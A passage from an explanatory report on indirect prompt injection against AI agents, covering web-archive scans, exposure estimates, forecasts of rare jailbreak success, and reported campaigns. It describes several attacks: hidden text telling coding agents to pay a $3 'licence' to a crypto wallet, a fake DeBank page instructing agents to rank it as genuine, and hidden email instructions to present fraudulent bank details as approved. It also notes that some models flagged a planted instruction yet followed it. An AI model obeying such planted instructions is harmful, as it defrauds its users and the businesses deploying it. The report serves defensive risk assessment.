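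In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The experiment ended once the model had written its summary, so it did not test whether an agent would go on to buy something or send an email.

### Google's scan and the trend over time

In April 2026, Google published a scan of the same archive, whose monthly editions contain 2–3 billion pages. Its software first searched for familiar phrases. Google then used Gemini to judge whether each passage fit the page, and people checked the results.

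Google mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some wanted assistants to change their tone, while others tried to keep AI readers away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Some promotional injections were more elaborate. One appeared to come from automated SEO software, which would let a business plant such text without its staff writing an attack.

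Google counted 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. A single three-month comparison is also a weak basis for a forecast, though the number would triple in a year if that pace continued.

The security company Forcepoint ran its own scan. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several domains suggested organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse but no proof of coordination. Website owners may be copying the trick from one another.

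### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. These scans therefore leave out the kind of text that a hotel chain's agent reads when it answers complaints on social networks. Google has left social media for a separate study.

Both scans also start from known phrases, so they can miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. The StakeBench review that imitated a delivery notice might contain none of the 3,963 phrases, and a false bestseller badge would contain none either. The missed attacks may be more effective than the ones found, because 99% of the injections in the survey openly tried to replace the model's task, a method developers know well and train their models to resist.

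The archive excludes private channels such as emails, sales forms, chat messages, uploaded files and the links in which Microsoft found 50 promotional prompts aimed at assistants' memories. An attacker can also build a website that shows planted text only to AI agents and a harmless page to all other visitors, including the archive's crawler. The survey's count is therefore a minimum, even for the public web.

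### Estimating one agent's exposure

The survey still allows a rough estimate for an agent that reads pages at random. Let *N* be the number of pages it reads, *d* the share of pages with an injection and *q* the share of injections it obeys. Then

expected number of injections obeyed = *N* × *d* × *q*

In the survey, 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages contained injections, so *d* was about 8 per million. For every million pages it read, an agent would be expected to obey the injections on about 0.65 pages at the highest compliance rate (8%), 0.31 at the average rate for plain text (3.9%), and 0.09 at the average rate for HTML (1.1%).

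The risk from reputation manipulation alone is even lower. The study found 1,257 pages attempting it across all its sources, or at most about one per million pages in Common Crawl. Even if 8% of these attempts succeeded, an agent would read about 12 million random pages for each successful manipulation.

A popular product can reach such volumes quickly. If 10 million people each had an assistant that read ten random pages a day, the assistants would read 100 million pages daily. If they followed 8% of the injections they encountered, they would follow about 65 a day. Most of these would produce nonsense or a refusal, because that is what most of the planted text is meant to cause.

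A shopping agent visits shops, and a search engine has usually chosen which pages it sees first, so the pages it reads are not a random sample of the web. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted text on the 10,000 most popular websites and a sharp rise beyond the top 100,000. An agent that stays on large retailers' sites may therefore encounter less of it than one that looks for bargains on obscure sites.

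### Why the estimate fails for targeted attacks

An attacker who plants text where an agent is bound to read it does not depend on chance encounters. If *V* is the number of times agents read that page, then

expected number of injections obeyed = *V* × *q*

The share of infected pages on the web doesn't affect the success rate of a targeted attack. Suppose a seller plants an instruction in a kettle listing and shopping assistants read the listing 5,000 times in a month. At a compliance rate of 8%, the assistants would obey the seller 400 times. If they had read 5,000 random pages instead, the expected number would be 0.003. The targeted attack would succeed about 124,000 times as often with the same models and the same compliance rate.

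Advert checkers and agents that process sales forms must read whatever outsiders submit, so the rarity of prompt injections on the web does not protect their operators.

The compliance rate may be higher too. The 8% figure comes from fixed text that was not tailored to any of the tested models, whereas adaptive attackers have achieved success rates above 90% against several defences in laboratory tests. A seller who can repeatedly query the marketplace's assistant is closer to an adaptive attacker, although current models and limits on repeated attempts may keep the seller's success rate far below 90%.

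### How rare failures become regular events

High volume also means that attacks that rarely work can still succeed often. Suppose 0.01% of attacks on an outdoor shop's chatbot succeed, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on direct injections. A test of 1,000 independent attacks would have a 90% chance of finding no failure. If the shop then received 20 attacks a day, it could expect one to succeed about every 16 months. A supplier whose chatbot ran in 10,000 such shops could expect 20 successful attacks a day.

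This calculation uses one average rate, but some messages are much more effective than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, presents a way to predict how effective the strongest messages will be before anyone sends them. The method starts with a message's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can measure this by sending the same message many times.

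As with repeated sampling, many messages that each rarely work can together make a failure almost certain. To predict the strongest message, the researchers define *Q*(*n*) as the elicitation probability that only one message in *n* reaches or exceeds. They found that for large *n* it approximately follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *c* and *k* are positive constants that the tester estimates from the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies −log *Q* by the same fraction.

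Suppose testers send the shop's chatbot 1,000 different requests for a forbidden discount, many times each. The top one in 100 works 0.1% of the time, and the top one in 1,000 works 1% of the time. Here −log *Q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the formula extends that pattern:

| Messages received | How often the strongest one is likely to work |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
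| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 26% (forecast) |

If the testers had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, they would most likely have seen no failures. But they should expect one request in 100,000 to work about 13% of the time. If the person who wrote that request posts it online, anyone who copies it has a 75% chance of getting a discount within ten independent tries. If each shop receives 20 attacks a day, one shop would take nearly 14 years to receive 100,000, but the supplier with 10,000 shops would reach that total in half a day.

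Two measurements are enough to illustrate the method but too few for a reliable forecast. Jones and colleagues used the ten highest values in each test. They tested the method on 2024 Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 messages to predict the strongest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a shop, a factor of ten could be the difference between giving away one free tent a month and giving away ten. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

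The forecasts assume that later messages come from the same population as the test messages. They do not cover attackers who study the chatbot and change their methods. A new sales campaign can change what customers ask, and a new model has different elicitation probabilities. The researchers suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, so the shop could measure its riskiest recent messages every week and check whether the highest values are rising. It would still have to watch separately for new kinds of attack.

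### Why incident counts are incomplete

Few companies publish how many attacks they receive or how many succeed, and the cases that become public are not a representative sample.

| Successful attack | Who is likely to notice | Why it may or may not become public |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults its own brand | The person who provoked it | That person wants to share the screenshot |
| A chatbot offers an absurd discount | The shop, when the order arrives | The shop may prefer to settle it quietly |
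| An agent leaks customer records | The shop, if it checks its logs | The law may require the shop to report it |
| An agent buys a rival's kettle | Possibly nobody | The shopper has a working kettle and no complaint |

Public cases fit this pattern. DPD's chatbot became widely known because a customer posted its replies. The owner who described an 80% discount did so anonymously. Meta's figure of 20,225 compromised Instagram accounts comes from its report to the Maine attorney general.

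Selective reporting can make a rare attack look more common than a frequent one. Suppose there are ten successful pranks and 1,000 diverted purchases in a year. If half of the pranks become public but only one in 10,000 diverted purchases does, readers would see five stories about pranks and probably none about purchases. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that recommendations are safe. It is somewhat better evidence that public insults are rare, because attackers want people to see them.

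Commercial interests also affect the evidence. Companies that run chatbots have reason to keep quiet about failures, and many of the published warnings come from firms that sell protection. A security firm can accurately report a planted page and still lead readers to overestimate the damage. Readers can check whether a figure refers to pages, attempts, successes in the firm's own laboratory or real victims. The scam advert reported by Unit 42, for example, was a real attempt with no confirmed success.

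An operator could collect better evidence without waiting for complaints by rerunning the agent on a random sample of completed purchases with the reviews removed. An employee would then have to read the reviews that changed the agent's choice, because many of them would be honest.

### Payment lures and tools for sale

From July 2026, security companies reported more attempts that could earn criminals money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines to rank their pages higher. This makes an agent more likely to read them, so the estimate for random browsing would understate the risk.

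One page imitated software documentation. Hidden text told programming agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then guided them through a payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The small sum may help the attack, since an agent allowed to make minor purchases might not ask its user first. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and the agent paid when using four of them (15%), including versions of Llama and Gemini. Because this was a closed test, the result does not show how many real agents paid.

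The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to rank it first as the genuine site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly classified it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but none of the models did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. A shopping assistant could use the same defence by checking a brand's web address against a verified list before paying.

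In *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, Tarre (2026) reported in July that the security company Proofpoint had seen criminals move from discussing attacks on closed forums to selling tools for them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools cost $150 a month and hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.

An email with hidden instructions can target the AI assistant that sorts or summarises an inbox, whereas ordinary phishing has to fool the person reading the email. An attacker might send a marketing department a fake supplier invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to present new bank details as already approved. The employee then sees the false claim in a summary from a trusted tool, without the odd spelling or strange sender that might have revealed the fraud.

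Such attacks may not need to succeed often to cover the subscription price. If each success earned $20, eight a month would be enough, which would take about 800 emails at a success rate of 1%. But the adverts only show what sellers think they can sell, and there is no public count of buyers or victims. Rapid7, another security company, notes that there is limited independent evidence of what many criminal AI tools can do. Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, although offers to hire AI specialists had increased since January.

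### Attacks run by AI agents

Criminals also use AI agents to attack ordinary software, which is a different problem from manipulating a company's model. In early November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had seen a surge in discovered software flaws but not yet a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

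Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining agent software designed for red teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. The NCSC did not say how many incidents there were, so the size of the rise is unknown.

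The weaknesses were familiar, and the NCSC said that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. For a shop, the more immediate danger may therefore be in the software around its chatbot. A plugin that accepts forged conversations might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent that tests thousands of websites could find it quickly.

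A shop whose API key is stolen could also end up paying for attacks on others. An API key is the password a company's software uses to access a model, and the supplier bills the company for all use of that key. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys. Bitsight also recorded a 67% increase in chatter about AI agents, which measures interest rather than attacks. A shop can limit the loss by keeping its key on the server, where visitors cannot read it, and by setting a spending cap. An alert set well below the cap gives the shop time to replace a stolen key before the cap shuts off the chatbot for its own customers.
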